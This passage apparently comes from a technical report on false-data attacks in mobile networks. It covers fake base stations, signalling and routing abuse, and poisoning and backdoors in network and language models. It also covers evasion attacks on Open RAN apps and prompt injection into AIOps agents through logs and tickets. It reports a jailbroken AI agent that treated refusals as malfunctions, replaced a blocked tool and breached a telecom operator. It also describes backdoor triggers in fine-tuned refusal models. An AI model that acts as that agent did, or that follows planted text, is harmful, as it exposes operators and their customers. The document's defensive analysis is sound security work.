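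To estimate the effect on a crowd, the researchers measured a real mast's signal around a football stadium, then simulated an attack from four one-watt transmitters just outside it. The attack reached 49,300 of the 50,000 seats, with a 90% success rate at those seats. They assumed that every phone was idle, so the result probably overstates the danger at a match where many spectators are filming or sending messages. But people do act on such alerts. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile, causing panic across the state.

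3GPP, which writes the mobile standards, deliberately left out authentication so that alerts could reach even phones without a valid subscription. Lee and colleagues proposed adding a digital signature and showed that it would fit in the message. Their modified test receiver accepted only signed alerts and ignored the false ones. They recommended starting with Presidential Alerts, which have a single sender and so need only one signing key. Phones would still need a rule for unsigned alerts during the changeover, since rejecting them could block a real warning.

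*Precheck Sequence Based False Base Station Detection During Handover* (2023) notes that 5G phones still had no way to authenticate the source of the information a base station broadcasts.

### False measurements in handover

The same gap can corrupt a decision that the network itself makes. As a phone moves during a call, it measures the signals of nearby stations and sends the results to its serving station, which uses these measurement reports to decide whether to hand the phone over to another station. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, an active phone might report the false station's strong signal, but the handover failed because the core network did not recognise the station.

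In 2021, Bitsikas and Pöpper made a false station copy the identity of a real one nearby. The phone measures a strong signal and reports it under the real station's name. The network accepts the report and tells the phone to switch to the real station, but the phone may connect to the false one instead. The attacker can then cut off the phone's service or, in some cases, relay and observe its traffic. The researchers found the weakness in 5G as well as in older generations.

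Encrypting the reports does not prevent this, because the phone's report is authentic and intact but attributes the signal to the wrong station.

Measurement reports can also help expose false stations. *Murat* (Nakarmi, Ersoy and colleagues, 2021), a study from the equipment supplier Ericsson, describes a detector that runs in the operator's network and compares ordinary phones' reports with what the operator knows about its stations. For example, if a phone in one town reports a strong signal from a mast in another, a false station may have copied that mast's identity. Users do not have to install anything, so the operator can draw on far more phones than a voluntary app could. A false station that copies a nearby mast would be harder to detect.

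### Callers, signalling messages and internet routes

Telephone companies long relied on one another to send truthful information. The caller ID number comes from the network where the call began, and receiving networks traditionally passed it on without checking it. A fraudster could therefore make a call appear to come from a bank or an engineer's own head office.

A newer pair of standards, STIR/SHAKEN, has the company originating a call sign the caller's number and state how confident it is that the caller may use that number. US regulators required large operators to adopt STIR/SHAKEN in the internet-based parts of their networks by mid-2021. The signature can get lost when a call crosses older equipment, and a careless company can sign a false number. Lee and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no cooperation from operators. The receiving phone calls the displayed number back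 and uses the signalling to check whether the phone at that number is making the call.

When a customer travels abroad, the foreign network sends the home network a signalling message specifying where to route the customer's calls and texts. In Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which dates from the 1970s, the home network had no built-in way to authenticate this message, so a false one could change the stored location and divert the customer's texts. In 2017, the operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had used SS7 to intercept its German customers' texts, which contained codes for approving bank transfers. 5G includes gateways that authenticate and protect messages between operators, but older networks still exchange SS7 messages.

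The internet's routing system can also act on false data. Each network announces which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. On 27 June 2024, a Brazilian network announced a route to 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a service that looks up the locations of websites. Some networks accepted the false route, and users lost access to the service. Cloudflare counted more than 300 affected networks in 70 countries but did not establish that anyone had acted on purpose.

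With the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of an address can sign a record of which network may announce it. Cloudflare had signed one, and networks that checked the record could reject the false route. The check covers only the network where a route supposedly ends, so an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the right network.

### Intruders in operators' systems

An intruder inside an operator's systems may be able to change stored readings, settings and logs directly. Public reports may show that an intruder got in or copied data, but they usually don't show that anyone altered the information behind a decision.

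Salt Typhoon, a group that US authorities link to China, broke into several American operators. Senator Ben Ray Luján lists Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile among them in *Signal Under Siege* (2026), the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's record of a December 2025 hearing. He says that the attack compromised the information of millions of people and that much about the damage is still unknown.

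Cisco's security researchers gave a more technical account in February 2025. In most of the cases they investigated, the intruders had logged in to network equipment with valid stolen passwords. They then changed device settings to keep their access and collect traffic, and deleted logs that could have revealed them. Deleting logs alters the data on which investigators base their decisions. Neither account describes the intruders feeding false measurements to an operator's engineers, as the Stuxnet malware did at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant.

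In a newer case, the attacker used AI. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on an investigation by the security company Malbear Labs, which found the attacker's working files on an unprotected server. An AI agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a European operator and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash, and its prompt of about 78,000 characters included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The person in charge sent only short messages, such as "Go on", and a few instructions about targets.

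The agent exploited conventional weaknesses. It entered through a flaw in Cisco software for telephone services, which Cisco had fixed in August, and then used flaws from 2013 and 2020 to reach other machines. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

Session transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory data. The agent also reported reaching subscriber billing records, millions of patient records and about 80 backups from a system that monitors customers' networks. Malbear did not say whether it had checked these claims with the victims or whether all 13 organisations had been breached. Mascellino does not mention any alteration of the victims' data.

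Even so, stolen data can help an attacker falsify data later. An intruder can use stolen private keys to sign false messages. Monitoring backups, if the agent really obtained them, could show which measurements an operator collects and which thresholds trigger an alarm, which is some of the knowledge an attacker needs for false data injection.

In January 2024, an intruder used a stolen password to enter Orange Spain's account at RIPE NCC, the registry that manages internet addresses in Europe, and changed the signed records of which network could announce Orange's addresses. Other networks use a system called RPKI to check routes against these records, so they rejected Orange's genuine routes. Many Orange customers lost internet access for several hours. The automated systems that rejected the routes followed rules written by people, and the false records had valid signatures.

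## Corrupting the data a model learns from

A false counter reading can lead to a wrong decision, but the next accurate reading can correct the error. If a model has learned from false readings, its later decisions can be wrong even when every new reading is accurate. Suppose the operator replaces the mast's fixed threshold with a program trained on several months of counter readings to forecast the next hour's traffic. If an attacker lowers the Friday evening readings during those months, the program will forecast low traffic on Friday evenings and may power down a busy mast, even if the attacker stopped before the program went into service.

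Poisoning means manipulating the data from which a model learns. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) also classes false labels as poisoning, along with the corrupted updates that computers may send one another when they train a model together. Unlike bias and drift, poisoning is deliberate. Retraining on fresh, representative data would correct bias or drift, but not poisoning if the attacker can access the fresh data too.

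Attackers can usually corrupt a model's training data without breaking into the database that stores it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of one type of classifier, notes that attackers usually cannot alter stored training data but may be able to supply new data. In a mobile network, they could do this through a phone, because every phone supplies measurements all day. Perin and colleagues add that poisoned data is especially hard to detect in large networks, where legitimate data already comes from many sources of uneven quality.

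### What a poisoned model gets wrong

Some attackers only want the model to perform badly. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) describes a network whose nodes train models together without a central server. When an attacker reversed every label in the training data of the 70 nodes with the most accurate models, average accuracy fell to 53%, about as good as tossing a coin. The errors also spread from node to node. These conditions favoured the attacker, since a real one might not know in advance which nodes perform best.

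Other attackers want errors only in chosen cases. A forecasting model might work well for every mast except one, or a ticket-sorting model might send one customer's complaints to the wrong team. Such attacks do not always require false labels. *Class 11*, a set of course notes by Team Gibbon, describes a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues in which the attacker could add only correctly labelled examples, so a person checking those labels would find no errors.

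A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen. The attacker must plant the backdoor during training and then present the trigger once the model is in use. The model can pass ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger.

### Learning once and learning continuously

If a model learns only once, an attacker has to corrupt its training data before training ends. *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Open RAN specifications require models to train offline before deployment, so that a half-trained program does not cause outages, and limit learning in the live network to fine-tuning. Regular updates help a model cope with drift, but they also give an attacker more time to corrupt the data.

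Suppose a detector monitors the traffic between two cities and raises an alarm when a day's traffic exceeds 1.5 times a baseline. Each night, it sets the new baseline to 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times that day's traffic. If the baseline is 100 Gbit/s (gigabits per second), a flood that brings traffic to 300 Gbit/s will trigger the alarm. A patient attacker instead adds just enough traffic each day to bring the total to 1.4 times the baseline, *B*. The new baseline is then 0.9*B* + 0.1 × 1.4*B* = 1.04*B*, so it rises by 4% a day without triggering the alarm.

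| Day | Baseline | Day's traffic | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 150 |
| 2 | 104 | 145.6 | 156 |
| 10 | 142.3 | 199.3 | 213.5 |
| 18 | 194.8 | 272.7 | 292.2 |
| 19 | 202.6 | 300 (the flood) | 303.9 |

After 18 days, three times the original traffic passes without an alarm. A more patient attacker could hold traffic at 1.1 times the baseline, raising the baseline by 1% a day, and get the same result in 70 days.

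By day 18, the attacker is sending about 173 Gbit/s of extra traffic, nearly as much as the flood itself requires. The flood must then follow at once, because a single normal day would bring the alarm level down to 288.5. The detector is a one-line formula that a person wrote, and most people would not call it AI, but it can be poisoned because it calculates "normal" from data that an attacker can influence.

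*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines this problem in a more elaborate detector for backbone networks, which carry internet traffic over long distances. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in traffic across all the links. It subtracts these patterns from new measurements and raises an alarm if what remains is too large. This resembles the residual test on the mast's counters, except that engineers can write down the mast's equations from its layout, while PCA learns its patterns from past traffic, typically a week of it.

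The attacker in this study wants to flood a victim with traffic that crosses the network unnoticed. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic, called "chaff", along the route that the flood will later take. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so the chaff makes large swings on that route look normal. To send chaff, the attacker needs control of some customers' computers or a router where the traffic enters the network. An attacker who knows nothing about the traffic adds chaff at random times, while one who can watch the entry link adds more when it is already busy.

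Small amounts of chaff compromised the detector, and moderate amounts brought its performance close to random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried an attack they called Boiling Frog, which adds small but growing amounts of chaff over several weeks while the detector retrains each week. It hid the flood as successfully as the one-week attacks and used far less chaff. Each retraining removed the anomalies the detector had noticed from the training data, but the detector had already learned from poisoned data.

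### How much poison a language model needs

An attacker's text makes up a tiny part of a language model's training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an implausible amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

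The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each one began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

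The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200. The models produced normal text without the trigger.

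The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect.

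If Souly and colleagues' finding carries over to an operator that fine-tunes a ticket-sorting model on its own solved tickets, a large archive would not protect the model by diluting an attacker's contribution. The operator should therefore ask how many tickets one attacker could get into the training set, whatever the size of the archive. It is uncertain whether the finding does carry over, because Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and a subtler one may need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally add later.

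### Backdoors in network control

In Open RAN, an operator may buy an xApp that its supplier has already trained, and the supplier may have added a backdoor. Lacava and colleagues tested this with an xApp that divides a base station's 50 blocks of radio capacity among three groups of users. The xApp used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the highest reward. The training data came from 73 hours of measurements on Colosseum, a large network emulator with real radios.

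In the experiment, the attacker was the supplier and had full access to the model and its training. The attacker replaced some measurements in a share of the training observations with trigger values and changed the rewards, so that the xApp learned to give broadband users only three blocks when the trigger appeared. One trigger used values that a base station could plausibly report, and the other used negative values, which a base station would never report. The table gives the success rate of SleeperNets, the better of two attack methods.

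| Share of observations poisoned | Success with plausible trigger | Success with impossible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Lacava and colleagues are not certain why the attack collapsed at 25%. One of their explanations is that so much poisoned data taught the xApp to always choose three blocks, with or without a trigger. An operator would notice that in testing and not deploy the xApp. The two triggers worked equally well, but a simple check that rejects negative values would stop only one of them.

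The researchers then ran a poisoned xApp on a live network in Colosseum with one test phone. The phone's group received about 30 blocks until the trigger arrived, and three most of the time afterwards. The phone's download speed fell by 87% on average. To deliver the trigger, an attacker would still have to alter live measurements, either on the link between the base station and the controller or through another application that writes to the controller's shared database.

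In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that the leading backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning are "unrealistically permissive" because they let the attacker read or even change the model's parameters, observations or rewards. This objection is weaker for a purchased xApp, because its supplier legitimately has all of this access. Lacava and colleagues think attacks by someone who can only tamper with the data are much less likely in Open RAN, because of the rule on offline training.

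The results also depend heavily on the task. TrojDRL, an older attack method, succeeded less than 1% of the time in the experiments by Lacava and colleagues. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on another xApp and reported a 100% success rate. That xApp chose between only two actions, compared with 21 for the earlier one, and the attacker poisoned half of the training episodes. These differences probably explain most of the gap, so the lower figure is the better guide to a real controller with many options.

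### Base stations that train together

Base stations can use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling their data. Each station trains a copy on its own measurements and sends the resulting parameters to a central server. The server combines the parameters and sends the result back to every station, so a fault at one station can affect all the others.

*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for the same kind of decision as the one about the mast at night. Twenty small base stations learned when to sleep, while a large one stayed on to maintain coverage. The attacker controlled three of the small stations. Changing about 5% of the training data reduced the network's total throughput by 10.2% and its energy efficiency by 3.9%.

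An attacker did far more damage by sending the server false parameters than by poisoning the data. The stronger of two such attacks cut throughput by 69.3% and energy efficiency by 79.5% in a system meant to save electricity. Zhang and colleagues explain that the surrounding clean data dilutes the effect of poisoned data, while false parameters change the model directly.

### Defences during and after training

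The obvious defence is to filter out suspicious data before the model learns from it. Filters mostly look for values that differ from the rest, but genuine data can differ too. When Zhang and colleagues gave all twenty stations the same traffic, the poisoned models stood out clearly. With realistic differences between stations, the unpoisoned models were scattered as well, and some could be mistaken for poisoned ones. A filter like this might well exclude a station beside a stadium, whose data the other models could use to learn about crowds. It would also miss an attacker who stays at 1.4 times the baseline.

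Mayhoub and colleagues describe one proposal that filters data by source. One xApp assesses how risky each phone is, another checks for misbehaviour, and an rApp manages the response.

An operator can also filter the measurements that reach a finished xApp to try to remove the trigger. This suits a bought xApp because the operator doesn't need access to the model's internals. The defence by Uddin and colleagues first learns from clean recordings how measurements normally move together. If two counters always show equal values, the filter replaces each pair with the nearest equal pair, so a trigger that changes 40 and 40 to 45 and 35 disappears. A trigger that changes them to 20 and 20 gets through because those values look normal for a quiet evening.

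The real filter works on 160 numbers at a time and has the same limit. In the main test, it restored the xApp's normal performance against all four attack methods, but the researchers had restricted the triggers to the kind of change that the filter removes. Without that restriction, it recovered at most 22% of the lost performance for three of the four methods. A neural network trained to reproduce normal measurements recovered at least 94% for all four. All these tests used recorded data, and the researchers have not yet tried the defence on a live controller.

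Robust statistics reduce the influence of extreme values without deciding which are malicious. For example, the five traffic readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean of 12 and a median, or middle value, of 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 94, the mean rises to 28 but the median stays at 12. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest readings before averaging, also stays at 12. Perin and colleagues recommend both the median and the trimmed mean for combining updates in federated learning. Antidote, the defence by Rubinstein and colleagues, applies the idea to PCA. It looks for patterns using the median distance from the middle value, which in the example is 1 before and after the attack. They found that Antidote resisted poisoning far better than ordinary PCA and performed about as well when there was no attack.

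A median stops being reliable once more than half of the values are false. Suppose the detector between the two cities used the median of the last 31 days as its baseline, and normal traffic was always 100. Fifteen days at 140 would leave the baseline unchanged, and the sixteenth would raise it to 140. The attacker could then repeat the process from the new baseline.

Another approach, deep partition aggregation, limits how much any one contributor can change. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Each example goes into only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. If 15 models vote 11 to 4, an attacker has to change at least four votes to reverse the result.

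*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how splitting the training data among separate models affects accuracy, attack success and electricity use. With the data split into 15 parts, accuracy stayed around 80% as the poisoned share rose from 5% to 40%. The attack caused fewer than 1% of its intended errors when the poisoned share was 15% or lower, but 28% when it was 40%. Splitting the data further gives each model less to learn from. With 500 parts, accuracy fell to about 50%, and the computer used over 200 watt-hours more electricity than with 15, an increase of more than 10%.

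Those figures compare two settings of the defence, so they do not show how much more the defence uses than a single undefended model. The researchers also used a standard collection of small photographs, not network data, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to a telecom model's accuracy. Losada and colleagues add that running many models may take too long for a controller that has to respond within a second.

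Limits per contributor also assume that the operator can tell contributors apart. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could add fake participants to the training instead of taking over real ones. In their own best defence, each base station compares the shared model's choices with those of its own model on local data, and stops learning from the shared model if they differ too much. This restored about 95% of normal performance without requiring the operator to identify malicious participants. However, each station needs enough data of its own to recognise bad choices, which a newly built station would lack.

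A trusted test set, which the operator collects separately and keeps out of the attacker's reach, will reveal a drop in a model's overall performance. It would have revealed the vehicle network's fall to 53%. It will miss a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger, and it will miss an error confined to one mast if it has no data from that mast.

For the detector between the two cities, the equivalent is an old baseline that somebody has checked. If the operator requires a review whenever the current baseline exceeds the old one by 30%, the slow attack will trigger a review after seven days. A new data centre that legitimately doubles the traffic will also trigger one, so a person will have to determine whether an attack caused the increase.

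If the operator finds poisoned data, the surest remedy is to discard the model and retrain from a copy of the data that predates the attack. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data is less reliable. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, it weakened a backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

To retrain the model, an operator must know when the attack began, which is hard for an attack that grew by 4% a day. The model also loses whatever it learned from honest data since then. The copy must also be clean. When Uddin and colleagues let triggered measurements make up 10% of their filter's reference data, the filter's recovery rate against one attack dropped from 99.9% to zero. An operator that bought its xApp has a more basic problem, because the training data belongs to the supplier, who may have planted the backdoor.

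## Misleading a model already in use

A model trained only on accurate data can still give a wrong answer if an attacker controls its later input. For example, an attacker who alters tonight's readings can make the mast's traffic-forecasting program predict a quiet hour, even if the operator trained it on accurate readings. If the operator also uses a language model to read fault reports, the attacker can write a report that leads the model to recommend powering the mast down.

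Altering the readings is an example of evasion, in which an attacker changes a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Evasion exploits the way a model maps numbers to answers. The false report is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. This works because the model fails to separate instructions from data.

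*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) notes that older network models take a fixed set of numbers, while language-model agents take in free text from system logs, suppliers' software and the details phones send about themselves. To mislead an older model, an attacker usually has to calculate the right change to its numbers, and can only push it towards an answer it already gives in other cases. An attacker can mislead an agent by planting ordinary sentences in the text it reads, and may get it to do anything its software tools allow.

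### How small changes add up

A model can be written as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an answer *f*(*x*). The attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies two conditions:

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first condition means the answer changes. In the second, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the input and ε is the largest change the attacker allows, perhaps because a bigger one would set off an alarm. In a targeted attack, *f*(*x* + δ) must also equal an answer the attacker has chosen.

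Suppose a model uses 100 readings to decide whether the mast stays on. Each reading is the fraction of its radio capacity, from 0 to 1, that one of 20 nearby sectors used in one of the last five quarter-hours. The model multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results and keeps the mast on if the total is above 2.0. Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average size is 0.2. Tonight the total is 2.6, so the mast stays on.

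The attacker lowers each reading with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each reading with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 on average, so 100 changes lower it by 1.0, to 1.6. The mast powers down, although no reading has moved by more than five percentage points.

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight is exactly 0.2 in size, random errors typically move the total by about 0.1, a tenth as much as the attack. A model that stays accurate when sensors are faulty may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker. The gap between the effects of an attack and of random errors widens with the number of inputs. With 10,000 readings and the same weights, the attack would move the total by 100 and random errors by about 1.

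The calculation works whether a computer learned the weights or an engineer chose them, but it depends on the model having many inputs that each count a little. The original power-saving rule uses only the total traffic, so an attacker would have to hide more than 20 of the mast's 70 Mbit/s to get below the threshold of 50.

The attacker needs to know the weights to choose the direction of each change. A neural network has no single weight for each input number, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way a small change to each number would move the answer for a given input. The fast gradient sign method then changes every number by ε in the harmful direction, as in the example. An attacker without a copy can collect the model's inputs and answers and train a substitute on them. Changes that mislead the substitute often mislead the original too.

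### Tests on two Open RAN applications

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on one xApp and one rApp using substitute models. "Black-box" means the attacker does not know how the victim's model works. In the main scenario, the attacker has installed a malicious application on the operator's own controller. This application can read the victim's measurements and answers, and write to the database that supplies the victim's input.

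They consider this access plausible because operators may give an application permission to write data when it only needs to read them. Security checks before installation can also miss malicious code that activates later. Even so, write access gives an attacker considerable power. The attacker could also use it to enter large, obvious falsehoods, so evasion mainly helps them avoid notice.

The xApp looked for radio jamming. The researchers built a small mobile network with real radios, including a base station, a phone and a jammer. The main version of the xApp examined spectrograms, which are images of a signal's strength at different frequencies over time. When it detected interference, the base station adjusted its transmission settings to limit errors. The researchers recorded the xApp's answers to 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with interference, and trained several substitutes. The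 most accurate one matched the xApp's answer 99.6% of the time.

The xApp had to act within a second, but calculating a tailored change for one spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with one substitute and 4 seconds with the most accurate one. The attacker would have failed to alter 64.5% of the spectrograms with the faster substitute and 87.5% with the slower one. The researchers therefore calculated in advance a single "universal" change that misleads the model on most inputs. The table shows the xApp's accuracy under both kinds of attack when the attacker uses the most accurate substitute and the delay is ignored.

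| Largest change allowed (ε) | Accuracy with tailored changes | Accuracy with one universal change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% |

Only the largest setting of the universal change pushed accuracy below the roughly 50% that tossing a coin would give. If the image values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range, although the average change was about 0.16. A person might well notice this in an image, but an automated loop may run without anyone checking the images.

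In the live network, the universal change made the xApp miss the jammer. The base station then kept its settings fixed, which increased errors and reduced throughput.

The rApp made decisions much like the one about the mast at night. In each sector, one cell provided basic coverage and two others added capacity. A neural network took as input how busy these cells and their neighbours were, then chose one of six actions, such as switching off one or both of the extra cells. The researchers trained and tested it on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network.

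With ε at 0.5, the best universal change based on a substitute model of a different design produced the attacker's chosen action in 68.8% of attempts and a wrong action of any kind in 90.0%. With ε at 0.05 and the same substitute, the rates were 1.2% and 7.5%. In a network emulator, the attack switched off two of six extra cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the cell that provided basic coverage, and download throughput fell suddenly.

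The results show that a malicious application inside the network can do real damage, but they are weaker evidence that tiny, invisible changes are enough. A fixed rule against switching off extra cells at busy times of day would also have blocked the attack in the emulator, because altering traffic readings does not change the clock.

### Hardening the model or checking its input

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Gajjar and colleagues added 10,500 altered versions to a set of 1,500 ordinary spectrograms, using seven sizes of alteration. They also tried defensive distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an old one so that small changes in the input have less effect on the answer.

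Against the xApp, the attacker had to make the average change 0.05 larger to overcome distillation and 0.16 larger to overcome adversarial training. An average change of 0.35 defeated both. The result may overstate how well adversarial training protects the xApp, because the researchers made the altered training examples with the same substitute that the attacker used. A real operator would have to guess how the attacker had built the substitute.

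An operator can also check measurements before a model uses them. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) puts a detector in an xApp. The detector learns how performance measurements normally change over time and looks for sequences that do not fit. Base stations typically send these measurements once a second, which leaves enough time for the detector to run.

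That framework assumes that the controller is trustworthy and that the attacker falsifies measurements before they reach it. In the experiments by Gajjar and colleagues, the malicious application was already inside the controller and could alter measurements after they arrived. They recommend monitoring the shared database, watching how applications behave after installation, and regularly reviewing their permissions. Reviewing permissions seems to offer the most protection for the effort, because an application without write access to the database cannot use it to mislead others.

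### Why language models mix up data and instructions

A developer who builds a ticket-reading system usually writes instructions such as "summarise the fault and name the team that should fix it". The system adds the customer's ticket and sends everything to the language model as one prompt. If the ticket contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it.

People in computer security often compare this with SQL injection, an attack known since the 1990s. Suppose an engineer types a mast's name into a search box, and a program pastes the name into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL instead, the database may run it as part of the command. The attacker could then read or change the entire register of masts.

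A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name and supplies the typed text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the slot as a mast name to look up, which in this case would match nothing.

Language models have no such slot, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model receives all its text, whether from the developer or a stranger, as one sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next token. The developer can mark the ticket as data, but the marks and their explanation are tokens in the same sequence. They can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the ticket, but cannot rule it out as a parameterised query does.

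David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary program of this kind, but he regards language models as "inherently confusable". He advises limiting the harm an attack can do and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

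SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### A false explanation in the logs

Logs are a convenient place to plant text because many record what outsiders send. A web server may log the address of a nonexistent page that someone requests, and a login system may log a made-up username. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

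*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues at RSAC Labs and George Mason University, tests what happens when an AI agent reads such logs. They released the study in August 2025 and extended it for a 2026 security conference. AIOps is short for "AI for IT operations". The agents investigated faults by reading logs and performance figures and running commands, then proposed a repair.

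The attacker had no password and knew nothing about the agent. An automated tool sent faulty requests to a public website, and the error logs recorded part of each request. The recorded text contained a plausible but false explanation for the errors and a "fix" that would weaken the system's security, such as returning to an older program version with a known flaw. The errors also set off the alarm that started the agent, which in most of the tests took more than 100 errors in a minute.

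The researchers tried three harmful fixes on three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. They used two types of agent, each with two OpenAI models, and ran every combination five times, for 180 trials. The agent recommended or carried out the attacker's fix in 90% of the trials. The August 2025 version of *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* had reported 89.2% in 120 trials on two of the applications.

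Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against the older GPT-4o. Both models are well out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would perform. The trend suggests that attacks on a newer model would succeed less often, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

A reader of *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier, 2025) objected that real systems usually clean up telemetry before anyone uses it. The hotel application partly supports this objection, because the attacker could plant text there only in recorded web addresses, where automatic encoding garbled it. The attack still succeeded in 82% of trials on that application, compared with 97% on the social network, so incidental cleaning reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

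When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with commands from ten well-known types of prompt injection, the agent never chose the harmful fix. It identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of these trials. The false explanation seems to have worked because it resembled evidence about the fault, which the agent was supposed to look for.

Schneier calls it an "input integrity attack", and it has much in common with the false data in earlier sections. The log entry is authentic and intact, because the server did receive that text, but the explanation in it is false. A language model with a perfect equivalent of parameterised queries would treat the entry as data, but it could still base its diagnosis on the false explanation, as an inexperienced engineer might.

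### Taking outside text out of telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing such text before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, their software sends a harmless, unique marker through each public entry point of the application. It then searches the logs for the marker to find every field that an outsider can influence. A language model writes a template for each affected type of log entry to separate those fields from the rest. The researchers advise having a person check the templates.

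Once the agent is running, the software replaces the contents of these fields with neutral labels. For example, a username that contains a false explanation becomes "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still link 40 errors to one user. Engineers can still read the original logs.

This protection stopped all the attacks. RSAC, the company whose laboratory led the study, reports that its agents performed almost identically with and without it. This makes sense for most computer faults, since an engineer seldom needs to know what username an outsider invented.

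However, the researchers tested the protection only against the original attacks, not against new ones designed to defeat it. A new attack might use a log field that the setup missed. The researchers argue that the operator can find such fields more easily because it has the application's source code. They acknowledge that the templates may not work for logs without a regular structure, and that the protection cannot stop an attacker who corrupts the agent's tools or other sources of information.

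In an operator's network, the method would work well for alarms, counters and most equipment logs. It would work much less well for trouble tickets, because the customer's words are often the only description of the fault. Replacing them with "Complaint#12" would stop the attack but make the ticket useless.

### Tickets, documents and network intents

Pasquini and colleagues point out that some agents begin work when somebody files a ticket. An attacker who can file one therefore chooses when the agent starts and can make malicious text the first information it receives, without having to cause hundreds of errors.

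Planted text stays effective for longer when it is in a document that the system can retrieve. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the language model's prompt. An operator's collection might include equipment manuals and thousands of solved tickets. If an attacker gets a false repair instruction into one solved ticket, the software may add it to the prompt whenever a similar fault occurs, perhaps months later.

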